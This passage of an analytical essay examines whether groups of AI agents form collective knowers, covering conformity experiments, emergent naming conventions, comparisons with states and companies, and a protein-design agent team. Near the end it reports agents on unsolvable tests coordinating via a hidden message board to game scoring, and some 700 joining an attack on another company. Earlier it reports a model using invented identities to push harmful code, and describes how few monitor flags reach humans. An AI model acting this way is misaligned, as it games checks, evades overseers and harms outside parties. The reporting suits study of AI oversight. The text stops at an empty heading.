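A group can correct a shared mistake only if a member who sees it doesn't give in to the others. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested this with a version of Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people often agreed with a group that was obviously wrong about the length of a line. Each of 12 language models answered questions from nine tasks after seeing the same wrong answer, written by the researchers, from seven other participants. The models dropped their own judgement and adopted the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time, or 6.7 per cent when they reasoned step by step before answering. People in a comparable experiment gave in about 32 per cent of the time.

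The models also reacted to who the other participants were. The next table shows how often models gave in when they answered without step-by-step reasoning and the researchers labelled the participants.

| Labels | Wrong majority has the model's own label | Wrong majority has the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same or different model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

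Labelling the majority as human or as models from the same family didn't significantly change the result from the 13.3 per cent seen without labels. Meaningless colour labels had the largest effect. A model that rejects a wrong answer because it came from Group Green has avoided a mistake but hasn't corrected one, since it would presumably have been just as suspicious of a right answer from that group. Soffer and colleagues stress that such a model hasn't checked any facts.

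They then added an eighth participant who gave the right answer. Among people, one ally of this kind reduces conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. For the models, an ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference. When the model shared a label with the majority, an ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4 per cent. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) placed one agent among six others. Conformity rose sharply when the number who agreed on a wrong answer went from five to all six, so a lone dissenter seemed more useful in that study.

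Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the effects of the labels, which is encouraging because many current systems reason this way. Still, even a 6.7 per cent chance of giving in per exchange could matter in a long collaboration. Over ten independent exchanges, a lone agent would give in at least once about half the time. The real figure could be lower, since an agent that has resisted once may be more likely to resist again. A wrong majority can also form without anyone scripting it, as happened when agents on the July message board came to share a false belief.

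When models give in to a mistaken majority, they share an error that looks like agreement. A model that resists shows good individual judgement, but that may not help the group. If seven agents vote for the wrong answer and one holds out, the majority vote still produces the wrong answer. To correct the mistake, the group needs a procedure that lets one well-supported objection reopen a question the majority considers closed.

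### Conventions that no member started with

Populations of agents can also settle on something that their members didn't favour at the start. Ashery and colleagues (2025) showed this with the naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent encounters. Nobody asks the population as a whole to agree, but it usually does, and Ashery and colleagues found that it can strongly favour one word even when single agents have no preference. Flint et al. explored how the result depends on the number of agents.

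Flint et al. used four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, such as "straight" and "gay". They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible state of its memory, and used these probabilities to simulate populations that would have taken too much computation to run directly. The simulations closely matched runs of the actual models. In populations of 24, interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents already had, create one where they had none, or reverse one. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

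Larger populations had more predictable outcomes. GPT-4o agents choosing between the words "White" and "African" were close to neutral individually, but the share of populations that settled on "African" rose from 63 per cent in small populations to 100 per cent in large ones. Some populations became fully predictable with only two agents, while others needed about 10,000. A developer who tested one agent, or even twenty, could therefore misjudge how thousands would behave.

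A group can develop a new bias because its members' preferences can change as they meet one another. A model with an empty memory may choose evenly between two words, yet respond more strongly to a past success with one than to a past success with the other. This difference starts to affect its choices after a few encounters, and further encounters magnify the effect. No member shows the bias at the start, but it follows from how each member reacts to its experience, so an individualist like Velasquez could accept this account.

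Such a convention is a collective result and not just an average, because averaging neutral or opposite preferences wouldn't produce it. But it isn't a judgement about the world, since neither word is the right answer and the population can't be mistaken about it or find evidence against it. As with Riedl's guessing groups, structure in the population doesn't prove that the population believes anything. If the same process settled a question of fact, such as which of two drugs is safer, the population could reach a confident consensus unrelated to the drugs' actual safety.

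### Diverse teams and scripted teams

Despite these results, Singer and Garzino Demo argue that the biggest intellectual advances will come from diverse groups of AI agents, not from a single superintelligent one. They base this argument on research about human science. They claim, among other benefits of diversity, that a group whose members use different methods searches more widely. They cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a diverse group can be expected to beat a group of experts at a sufficiently difficult problem, because one member can often make progress where another gets stuck.

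A diverse group also doesn't give up on minority views too early. For decades, doctors disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers stopped looking for them. A few carried on, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were responsible. Singer and Garzino Demo think that a more uniform community might have abandoned the idea altogether. They also point out that it is hard for one researcher to be both cautious and bold, while a group can include some members who are cautious and others who are bold.

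They think all of this applies at least as strongly to AI, since the mathematics doesn't assume human members and AI agents lose less by working together. But it does assume that the members differ, and the studies of shared errors suggest that agents from different companies are less different than they look. This weakens the case for simply mixing models, though groups can still be made diverse in other ways, such as by giving agents different evidence or methods, as the classifiers of council recordings had. The ulcer case also suggests keeping some agents apart for a while, because a group that shares every message immediately may converge on whatever looks promising first.

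*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025), a NeurIPS position paper, criticises existing groups of language models by comparing them with what computer scientists have meant by a multi-agent system since the 1980s. In that tradition, an intelligent agent responds to its surroundings, takes the initiative and behaves socially, which means it can reason about what other agents want, negotiate with them and enlist their help. La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models do the first two. But developers train most models alone, to answer users, and then prompt them to play a part in a team. A central program or a fixed workflow usually decides who speaks to whom, and the agents take turns or work in parallel without having to cope with one another's timing. La Malfa and colleagues cite a survey that traced 37 per cent of the failures in such systems to poor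 coordination between agents.

They argue that many of these systems are closer to ensembles, which combine the outputs of separate components, than to societies. They also complain that researchers describe surprising group behaviour without measuring it, which makes coordination hard to tell from coincidence. They propose training models to cooperate and compete from the start. The experiments on hidden facts and debate support the comparison to ensembles, because agents that don't consider what others know, or that merely count others' answers, are acting as separate components. However, the paper covers the field only up to 2025, and its description fits poorly with later groups that have less central direction, such as *AutoScientists* and the July message board.

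The two papers are compatible, since one describes what AI groups could do and the other describes what most of them were. They agree that more copies of the same agent aren't enough. But neither settles whether a group can be an agent in its own right. A scripted team of very different models could give excellent answers yet have no autonomy from its makers, because they controlled every step. On the other hand, members that lack autonomy and social skills could still make up an agent, as neurons do. The group would need a way to revise its conclusions when its findings conflict. A test that scores only final answers can't detect whether a group has this ability, because a team that corrected its own mistake gets the same score as one that was right by luck.

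## Comparison with governments and corporations

Governments and companies are the groups that people most readily treat as agents, and they have had centuries to develop ways of finding things out and acting on what they learn. This makes them a benchmark for AI collectives. Some writers think governments and companies are already artificial agents, which would make AI collectives less novel than they seem.

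### Companies and states as artificial agents

On a common textbook definition, an AI agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors, such as cameras, and acts on it through actuators, such as motors. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that companies fit this definition. They also store knowledge and draw inferences from it, as an intelligent agent must. A company keeps some of its knowledge in databases and reports, but most of it is in the minds and skills of its staff. Some of its inferences follow set procedures, while others are decisions by one person that colleagues check against the company's goals before anyone acts. Kuipers puts governments, unions and churches in the same "genus".

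Kuipers's best evidence that a company is distinct from its members is that Apple forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. An individualist can answer that other people at Apple had more power than Jobs did. Kuipers accepts that one could call this office politics, but he thinks the politics was how the company made its decision, much as competing signals between neurons settle what a brain does. Velasquez could accept the example, because it shows only that Apple wasn't Jobs, not that Apple was anything more than the people who remained. Kuipers doesn't regard companies as people, because he thinks they have no consciousness, conscience or imagination.

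In *The Handover* (2023), the political scientist David Runciman similarly describes modern states and corporations as artificial versions of ourselves, which people built to make their lives safer and easier and which then acquired powers that no person has. He dates the modern state to the seventeenth century and the modern corporation to the eighteenth and nineteenth. He excludes ancient Rome, although it was powerful and long-lived, because people found it very hard to transplant its institutions. Modern states and companies follow a blueprint that works with different people in different places. Denmark and South Korea, for example, are both prosperous but have little else in common. Runciman calls the resulting growth in wealth and life expectancy the "First Singularity" and points out that the states and corporations behind it are now building AI.

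Runciman defines states and corporations by their ability to act, and he warns that something can act without thinking, as a thermostat does. He is also wary of the idea of group minds because people have often used it to silence dissenters. Yet he finds it hard to explain how states and corporations work without attributing to them some quality that isn't reducible to their members. His comparison is a good reason to expect that AI collectives could become powerful agents, but whether they could be knowers depends more on how they collect and use evidence.

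### Gathering information

A government can order people to answer its questions. The United States requires households by law to take part in a census every ten years, and many countries require doctors to report certain infectious diseases and companies to file accounts. This gives a government more complete information than anyone else could get, but it can also use its power to suppress what it finds. In 1937 a Soviet census counted millions fewer people than Stalin's government had claimed, largely because of famine. Instead of learning from the results, the government suppressed them and arrested statisticians who had worked on them.

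A company learns a lot by trading, because every sale records what somebody was willing to pay. To learn most other things, it has to ask people, who can decline to answer or say one thing and do another. In 1985 Coca-Cola changed the recipe of its main drink after taste tests in which most people preferred the new version. Many customers were furious, and the company brought the old recipe back within three months. The tests had measured which drink people liked better, but not how they would feel about losing the old one. Coca-Cola could correct its mistake quickly because angry customers have good reason to tell a company that it is wrong.

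AI agents mostly find things out by reading what others have written. A team of AI agents like Anthropic's can search many websites at once, faster than any market researcher could. It can't make anyone answer questions, so it can't learn a fact that nobody has published unless an agent has a tool for discovering it. Some agents do have such tools, and can, for example, run a program to see whether it works.

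Conversations with users are another source, though the agents don't always learn from them. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, its programming tool, between October 2025 and April 2026. The company learned how people direct an agent through technical work, but an agent in a new session would know about the findings only if somebody had trained it on them or given it the report. Similarly, a shop's owner may learn a great deal from sales records that the cashier never sees. Evidence contributes to collective knowledge only if it reaches the members or procedures that form the collective's judgement, so it's easy to overestimate what a group of agents knows by counting everything its makers have on file.

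### Deciding

A legislature decides by voting, and ministries work out how to carry out its decisions. The votes can conflict, as in Pettit's example of the party that voted for more spending and no new taxes. The US Congress votes on taxes and spending, which together determine how much the government has to borrow, but it also sets a separate limit on the government's debt. In 2011 and 2023, the limit nearly stopped the government from paying for things Congress had already approved. Both times, the Treasury used accounting measures to keep paying for a while, and Congress changed the limit shortly before the money would have run out.

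Officials noticed the contradiction, worked out when it would start to matter and told the legislators, who then reopened an earlier decision. This is a clumsy way for a group to keep its judgements consistent, but a group that can do it has more of what Pettit looks for in an agent than one that just adds up votes.

Companies rely more on rank. The dispute at Apple was partly about who should run the division that made the Macintosh computer, and the board backed the chief executive, John Sculley, against Jobs. This settled the matter because the company's rules, part of what French calls its internal decision structure, gave the board the last word. Apple reversed its judgement and brought Jobs back in 1997, when it had different managers and much more evidence about how it was doing without him.

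A coordinating agent may direct an AI collective, as a chief executive directs a corporation, or the members may vote, as in a legislature. Anthropic's research team has a coordinating agent, while the panel of three reviewers votes. Either kind of collective can decide in minutes. An engineer can also rerun the same decision with different members or a different rule to check whether the answer depended on the procedure, which is not possible with a legislature's past votes.

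Software is worse than a legislature at catching problems that its procedure doesn't check for. Members of Congress could notice that their votes on spending and debt conflicted even though the voting procedure didn't check for it. A program that only counts the reviewers' votes will report the panel's inconsistent verdicts and go on to the next case. The reviewers might spot the contradiction if they saw the totals, so designers could fix this fairly easily by showing them the totals and giving them a way to object. A legislature gets some of this protection without anybody designing it, because its members read the newspapers and talk to each other in the corridors.

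### Influencing people

A government can use the law to change what people do whether or not they agree. England banned smoking in enclosed public places and workplaces in July 2007, and smokers who thought the ban was foolish still had to go outside. Governments enforce such laws with fines, backed by courts and police.

A tobacco company that opposed the ban couldn't order anyone to smoke, but it could advertise where the law allowed, sign contracts with shops and lobby politicians. Kuipers thinks lobbying makes companies unusual artefacts, because they can help change the laws that define what a company is and may do. His example is *Citizens United*, a 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court decided that the right to free speech protects corporate spending to influence voters.

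An AI collective normally has no police and little or no money of its own. But its members can talk to people, and there is now good evidence that some of them are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. People in a control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

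All the humans except the ordinary laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The "selected laypeople" were among the best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament with 1,154 competitors. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Some later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

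| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | The AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to the control group. Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters' results, and no individual human had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

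The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Groups that made more claims, whether human or AI, tended to change people's minds more.

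Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and how strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had heard was inaccurate. A collective that used such models could therefore be very persuasive but very bad at weighing evidence. Its persuasiveness might even make its mistakes harder to correct, since people it had persuaded would be less likely to point them out.

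In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for it. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. In the other experiments, among people who gave their opinions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

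Paid volunteers who agree to a long chat are easier to reach than most voters, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI may struggle to get people's attention outside the study. Each conversation involved a single AI model, so the study measured what one member of a collective could do. A collective of a thousand agents could hold a thousand of these conversations at the same time, whereas a charity would need to hire a thousand canvassers. The agents might also share data on which arguments were working. The experiments didn't test whether this would make each conversation more persuasive.

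AI agents have already tried to persuade people for purposes that nobody gave them. Fourie describes an incident from a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. The model looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to get one of the maintainers to approve harmful code. This is very different from lobbying a parliament, but in both cases the lobbyist or model tries to influence somebody who can make a change that it can't make itself.

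However, not all the influence that AI systems exert is their own. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue for. If a campaign uses AI agents to persuade voters of something the campaign chose, within limits a developer set, most of the power belongs to the campaign and the developer.

### Who sets the aims and who can end the group

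A collective's autonomy from its makers depends on who sets its aims, who can change them, who pays for it and who can end it.

States have a lot of this autonomy, because the people who founded most of them are dead and their present members can rewrite the rules. The United States amended its constitution in 1919 to ban the sale of alcohol, and amended it again in 1933 to end the ban after it went badly. A state funds itself through taxes. Another state may destroy it, but it can also end itself, as Czechoslovakia did when its parliament voted to dissolve the country at the end of 1992.

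Companies are more constrained. In *Dodge v. Ford*, two shareholders sued because Henry Ford wanted to spend profits on expansion and cheaper cars rather than pay them out. Kuipers quotes the Michigan court's 1919 decision, which held that a company exists mainly for its shareholders' profit, and that its directors may choose the means to that end but not replace it with another. Kuipers also cites legal authorities who give directors more room, since a board can look after employees, customers or the climate if it can argue that shareholders will benefit in the long run. A company also depends on customers and investors for money. Its shareholders can wind it up, its creditors can bankrupt it, and the state can change the law under which it exists.

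Anthropic's research agents are a useful case because there are so many of them. In September 2026 the company published figures on how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a human supervised. It led 26 per cent of the research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction.

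Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas that Anthropic measured. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, that would require a system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Identifying the problem is the step most relevant to autonomy from makers. An agent that starts from a general instruction may choose its methods freely, but someone else has chosen its purpose. Claude's position is a little like that of Ford's directors, except that Anthropic also supplies all of Claude's computing and can turn Claude off.

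An automatic monitor also checks the agents' actions before they take effect. Anthropic looked at more than a billion decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. This low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 records a week, of which about 50 reach a human. So the agents work under human direction, but humans see very little of what they do.

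These 30,000 agents are probably not one collective. The figures don't show how many of them affect one another's work, and many may be doing unrelated jobs. Some could instead be members of the company itself. A workshop at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, asked how having AI members might change a group's obligations. If agents do a quarter of a company's research with only light supervision, it becomes hard to tell whether the company uses an AI collective or partly is one.

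It also matters whether a collective can't change its aims or merely doesn't. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* distinguishes between the changes an agent's design allows it to make to its own system of coordination, the changes it has permission to make, and the changes it actually makes. An office worker with full access to the company's computers may use it for only a few routine tasks, and an agent that could rewrite its own settings may leave them alone because its instructions forbid it. Permissions and monitoring can't guarantee that it always will. A collective with that access could therefore stop following its orders, while a voting panel whose rule is fixed in a separate program could not, even if both follow the same orders every day.

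| | Government | Company | AI collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | can compel answers, as in a census | sales records, and questions that people may refuse to answer | searches, tools and users' conversations |
| Deciding | legislators vote and ministries carry out the result | a board can overrule managers | a coordinating agent or a voting rule |
| Influence | law, backed by force | money, contracts and lobbying | fast persuasion in many conversations at once |
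| Who sets the aims | its own institutions | founders and directors, within the law | usually the people who run it |
| Who can change them | legislators and voters | directors, within limits that courts enforce | usually the people who run it |
| Who supplies the resources | taxpayers | customers and investors | usually a company |
| Who can end it | its own institutions, or another state | shareholders, creditors or the state | whoever controls the computers |

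### Scoring them by the same scale

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score AI agents from 0 to 5 on each of four properties. Autonomy is how little supervision a system needs. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and how much that environment matters, so complete control of a simulated world scores 3 and complete control of a physical one scores 5. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing a single aim directly, through breaking down and balancing several aims, to generating new goals without limit. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, from one game to every mental task people can do.

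The first three rows of the next table show Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores. The other rows are rough estimates, on the same scales, for the groups in this comparison. AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, and Waymo makes self-driving cars.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
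| National government | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Large company | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Anthropic's research agents in 2026 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 or 4 |

The agents get a 3 for autonomy because they do most of the work on many tasks themselves but depend on people for important decisions. The company's score for goal complexity is debatable. The company can interpret an aim as vague as long-term profit, which supports a 5, but *Dodge v. Ford* suggests that it can't generate new ultimate aims as freely as a government can.

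The table's autonomy scale is hard to apply to a democratic government because it is defined for systems with an outside principal who can take over. A democratic government answers to its citizens, who are also members of the state. Its score of 5 therefore means that it is supervised only from within. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable in an AI system, because the principal would lose control, unless the system's effects are contained and its capabilities are limited and reliably in line with people's aims. An AI collective that reached 5 might, unlike a democracy, have no human members to supervise it from within.

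Efficacy is also hard to rate on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which divides environments into simulated ones, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which a system affects the outside world only through people. An agent that breaks into another company's servers, as some did in July 2026, doesn't fit any of the three, because the servers aren't a simulation, the agent doesn't need a person to act for it, and it isn't handling physical objects as a robot does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that Claude can affect the world more directly through other programs, but their scale has no separate category for this, even though AI collectives do much of their work this way.

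The scores of a collective's members do not determine the collective's own scores either. If sixty agents could each act alone, but the collective required a coordinator to approve every action, the collective might act less freely than any of them. A group of narrow specialists could be more general than any one of its members.

None of the four properties in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile measures whether a system responds to evidence. The Soviet government of 1937 would have scored very high on all four, yet it arrested census officials for reporting an accurate count. The profile is useful for deciding how closely to watch a system, as they intended, but a separate test is needed to find out whether a group is an epistemic agent.

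### Members who can refuse and leave

Runciman observes that states and companies have always depended to some extent on the people who make them up, and that AI might change this. A government that wants to lock up its critics needs clerks to list them and police officers to arrest them. If enough of these people refuse, the policy fails. They can refuse partly because they have families, neighbours and beliefs that the government didn't give them.

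Members can also leave and say publicly why. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned in September 2026 and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Whether or not he was right, he could share with people outside the company a judgement he had formed inside it, and the company couldn't stop him from holding that judgement.

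AI agents can also refuse, because developers train many models to decline harmful requests. But an engineer who dislikes a refusal can reword the instructions, retrain the model or start a different one. Unlike employees, the agents can't leave for another job, and an agent that stops working doesn't report its concerns to a newspaper. A company that replaced its staff with AI agents might therefore lose a check on its conduct that had existed without anyone designing it.

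A collective of AI systems might also lack evidence that a company gets from its employees' lives outside work. An engineer at a car company also drives a car, and may hear from a cousin that the brakes squeal, so she can bring the company information it never asked for. Language models have a great deal of general knowledge, but all agents that run on the same model start with the same knowledge. After that, each agent learns only through its instructions, tools and messages.

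People's outside lives can also make a group worse at finding the truth. A manager may hide a failed trial to protect a bonus, and an official may tell ministers what they want to hear because she needs her salary to pay a mortgage. AI agents have no careers to protect. This might make them more candid, although the experiments with hidden facts suggest that agents can fail to share what they know even without a motive to withhold it.

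### Members that can be copied

Runciman's comparison depends on states and companies being easy to replicate, but he adds that people have often found this harder than they expected. Kuipers's account suggests one reason. If most of a company's knowledge is in the heads and habits of its staff, a rival that obtained every document would still lack most of that knowledge. By contrast, an engineer can copy an AI collective's members along with its files, and the copy can immediately do whatever the original could.

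An AI collective can also grow more easily, for the same reason. A firm that wants a thousand more researchers has to find them, hire them and wait while they learn the job, whereas a collective needs only the computing power to run more agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which people still choose the direction of research but a company of 100 people could do the work of an organisation of 100,000. The article adds that some things would go no faster, such as finding out what a drug does over decades of use. A collective would still have to wait for that evidence, however many agents it added.

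Copying also undermines any rule that depends on counting members. Kuipers says that the number of human beings is fairly stable because making a new one is slow and arduous, and that this lets the law assign rights and responsibilities consistently over time. Companies already strain this arrangement, since anyone can set up a dummy company to hide who is really acting. With AI agents it may break down completely. Suppose 60 agents vote on whether a compound is safe, 31 yes and 29 no. If somebody makes three copies of an agent that voted no, the collective's conclusion changes to no, by 32 to 31, even though the evidence is the same.

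A legislature doesn't have this problem, because nobody can create a hundred extra voters overnight. An AI collective that votes needs some protection against it. It could count the independent reasons for each answer instead of the agents who give it, or let only a fixed list of members vote. If its makers control the list, they can still decide the result by choosing who is on it. An organisation can survive having its members replaced one at a time, but in an AI collective this would also let the makers decide the result if every replacement were a copy of the same agent.

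### Legal standing

A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, and states can do much the same. AI collectives have no settled standing of this kind. Fourie classifies agency by whether it is legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types.

| Type | Example | Fourie's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| individual, moral, human | an adult who keeps a promise | conventional |
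| individual, legal, human | an adult who signs a contract | conventional |
| collective, legal, non-human | a company that sues another | conventional |
| collective, moral, human | a nation that shares the blame for a war | contested |
| collective, legal, human | a people that owes reparations | contested |
| collective, moral, non-human | a company that has moral duties | contested |
| individual, legal, non-human | an animal or an AI system with legal duties | controversial |
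| individual, moral, non-human | an AI system that deserves blame | controversial |

Fourie discusses single AI systems, whose legal agency is controversial. Everything in the table's third row, which includes the company, is settled because the law has long recognised companies and states. That recognition doesn't automatically extend to other non-human collectives. The table's wording would still put an AI collective in the third row, which would strangely give two AI agents a better claim to legal agency than one. If an AI collective ran a company, as Arbel and colleagues propose, the company would have the legal standing and the collective would act through it.

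For now, the law has to find a person or company behind the agents, which isn't always easy. Investigators traced the July attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI, but AI Frontiers warns that somebody could release agents anonymously, or that agents without a human principal could run on computers that nobody watches closely. It recommends giving agents registered identities so that investigators can trace an agent's actions to a responsible legal person. Fourie thinks that capable AI systems might one day have legal agency themselves, in addition to the responsibility of those who build and use them. But he leaves open how a court could hold such a system to its duties.

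A company's legal standing gives other people a way to find out what it knows. A court can order a drug company to hand over its trial results, put its scientists under oath and make it pay if it hid their findings. Someone who doubted an AI collective's claim that a drug was safe would have to sue the people who ran the collective, who might never have seen the evidence.

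## Two AI collectives examined

Two AI collectives have left unusually detailed records of how they reached their conclusions. Researchers built one, the Virtual Lab, to design proteins. The other formed in July 2026 without anyone planning it, when AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages.

### A research team with assigned roles

Kyle Swanson, James Zou, John Pak and their colleagues described the Virtual Lab in the journal *Nature* in July 2025. Stanford's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) explains how it works. A person gives a problem to an AI agent that plays the principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory. This agent decides what expertise the problem needs and creates other agents to provide it. For a project on the virus that causes COVID-19, it created an immunologist, a computational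 biologist and a machine-learning specialist. Every project also has a critic agent, which looks for weaknesses in the others' proposals.

The agents meet as a team or one-to-one. In a team meeting, the principal investigator sets the agenda, the others discuss it, and the principal investigator synthesizes the discussion. In a one-to-one meeting, a member discusses its ideas with the principal investigator. A meeting takes seconds or minutes, and several can run at once.

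The researchers chose the problem, ruled out ideas that would cost too much to test in a real laboratory, and supplied software such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They added other tools when the agents asked for them. According to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*, people also gave guidance at key moments but wrote only about 1 per cent of the words in the discussions.

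That figure is a poor measure of who was in control, because one sentence telling the team which virus to work on settles more than a long discussion of how to do the work. In *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) give a related warning that the quality of the team's output depends heavily on how the agendas are written.

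The agents did make some important choices. They chose nanobodies, which are small fragments of antibodies, over whole antibodies, reasoning that computers can model smaller molecules more reliably. Zou presents this as the agents' own idea, but CZ Biohub describes the task as designing "antibodies or Nanobodies", so the researchers may have named both options in advance. Even if they did, the agents chose between them by considering how far they could trust their own predictions, which is a sensible way for an inquirer to choose.

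### What the team designed and who tested it

The team started with four known nanobodies and looked for mutations that would make them bind to newer variants of the virus. Kim and colleagues describe the procedure that the agents put together:

- a language model trained on proteins estimated which mutations were plausible;
- a version of AlphaFold predicted how the best mutants would fit against the virus's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells;
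- a program called Rosetta refined the structures and estimated how strongly the two would bind;
- a weighted formula combined these results into one score for each design.

Pak's laboratory made and tested the resulting 92 designs. Bacteria could produce more than 90 per cent of them as soluble proteins, so most of the mutations had not ruined the nanobodies' structure. Two designs gained a new ability to bind. One, with four changes to a known nanobody, bound to the recent variants JN.1 and KP.3 and still bound strongly to the original strain. The other bound to JN.1, unlike the nanobody it was derived from.

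These tests show that two proteins stick to part of a virus. As of January 2026, researchers still had to establish how well the proteins stop infection, how they behave in the body and whether they are safe. The contribution of the agents' discussions is also hard to judge, because it depends on whether simpler methods, such as random mutation, would have matched their two successes in 92.

Some evidence suggests that the team's organisation mattered. Kim and colleagues report that groups of agents without special roles kept going over the same points and often failed to settle on a good strategy. The critic caught errors in code and in reasoning, and Zou thinks it also reduced how often the agents made things up. These findings are a reason to give agents different roles, but having different roles doesn't make the team itself an agent.

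### Whose judgements the Virtual Lab made

The principal investigator synthesized each discussion, so the team's conclusions about strategy may have been that agent's own. The list of 92 designs is a better candidate for a judgement of the team. The formula produced it, and probably no agent had an opinion about each design before the formula scored it. Similarly, the members of Pettit's worker-owned company settled the grounds, and the decision followed from them. But a lone scientist with the same software could have produced the same sort of list, so we don't need a group mind to explain it.

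The team could revise its judgements while it worked, because the critic sent mistakes back to the others. But people had to run the most important test of its predictions, in Pak's laboratory. When Stanford published its account, the researchers were giving the agents the results so they could improve the designs. The Virtual Lab could therefore learn from an experiment only if people ran it and reported the results.

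### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

In early July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of tests called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a secret code from a practice program by using one particular weakness in it. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another.

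The main account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The roughly 1,200 agents on the board posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

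Six hours after the first message, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages on the board. Most of the early messages asked for help, but the agents soon began working together to learn how the tests were scored and find a way to pass the impossible ones. They divided the work, and some agents became coordinators. The busiest coordinator in the early days sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments to others. Of 30 agents that METR examined at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

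That coordinator had inherited its project from an agent called PHASEONE10841, which had posted the first message on the main board. About ten hours later, the coordinator arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the coordinator noted that it could skip an inspection PHASEONE10841 had already done. It then took over the work and expanded it. Handovers like this let an organisation outlast its members, and nobody had told the agents to do it. However, one OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, so their readiness to cooperate may not have been new.

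### Signals, owners and vetoes

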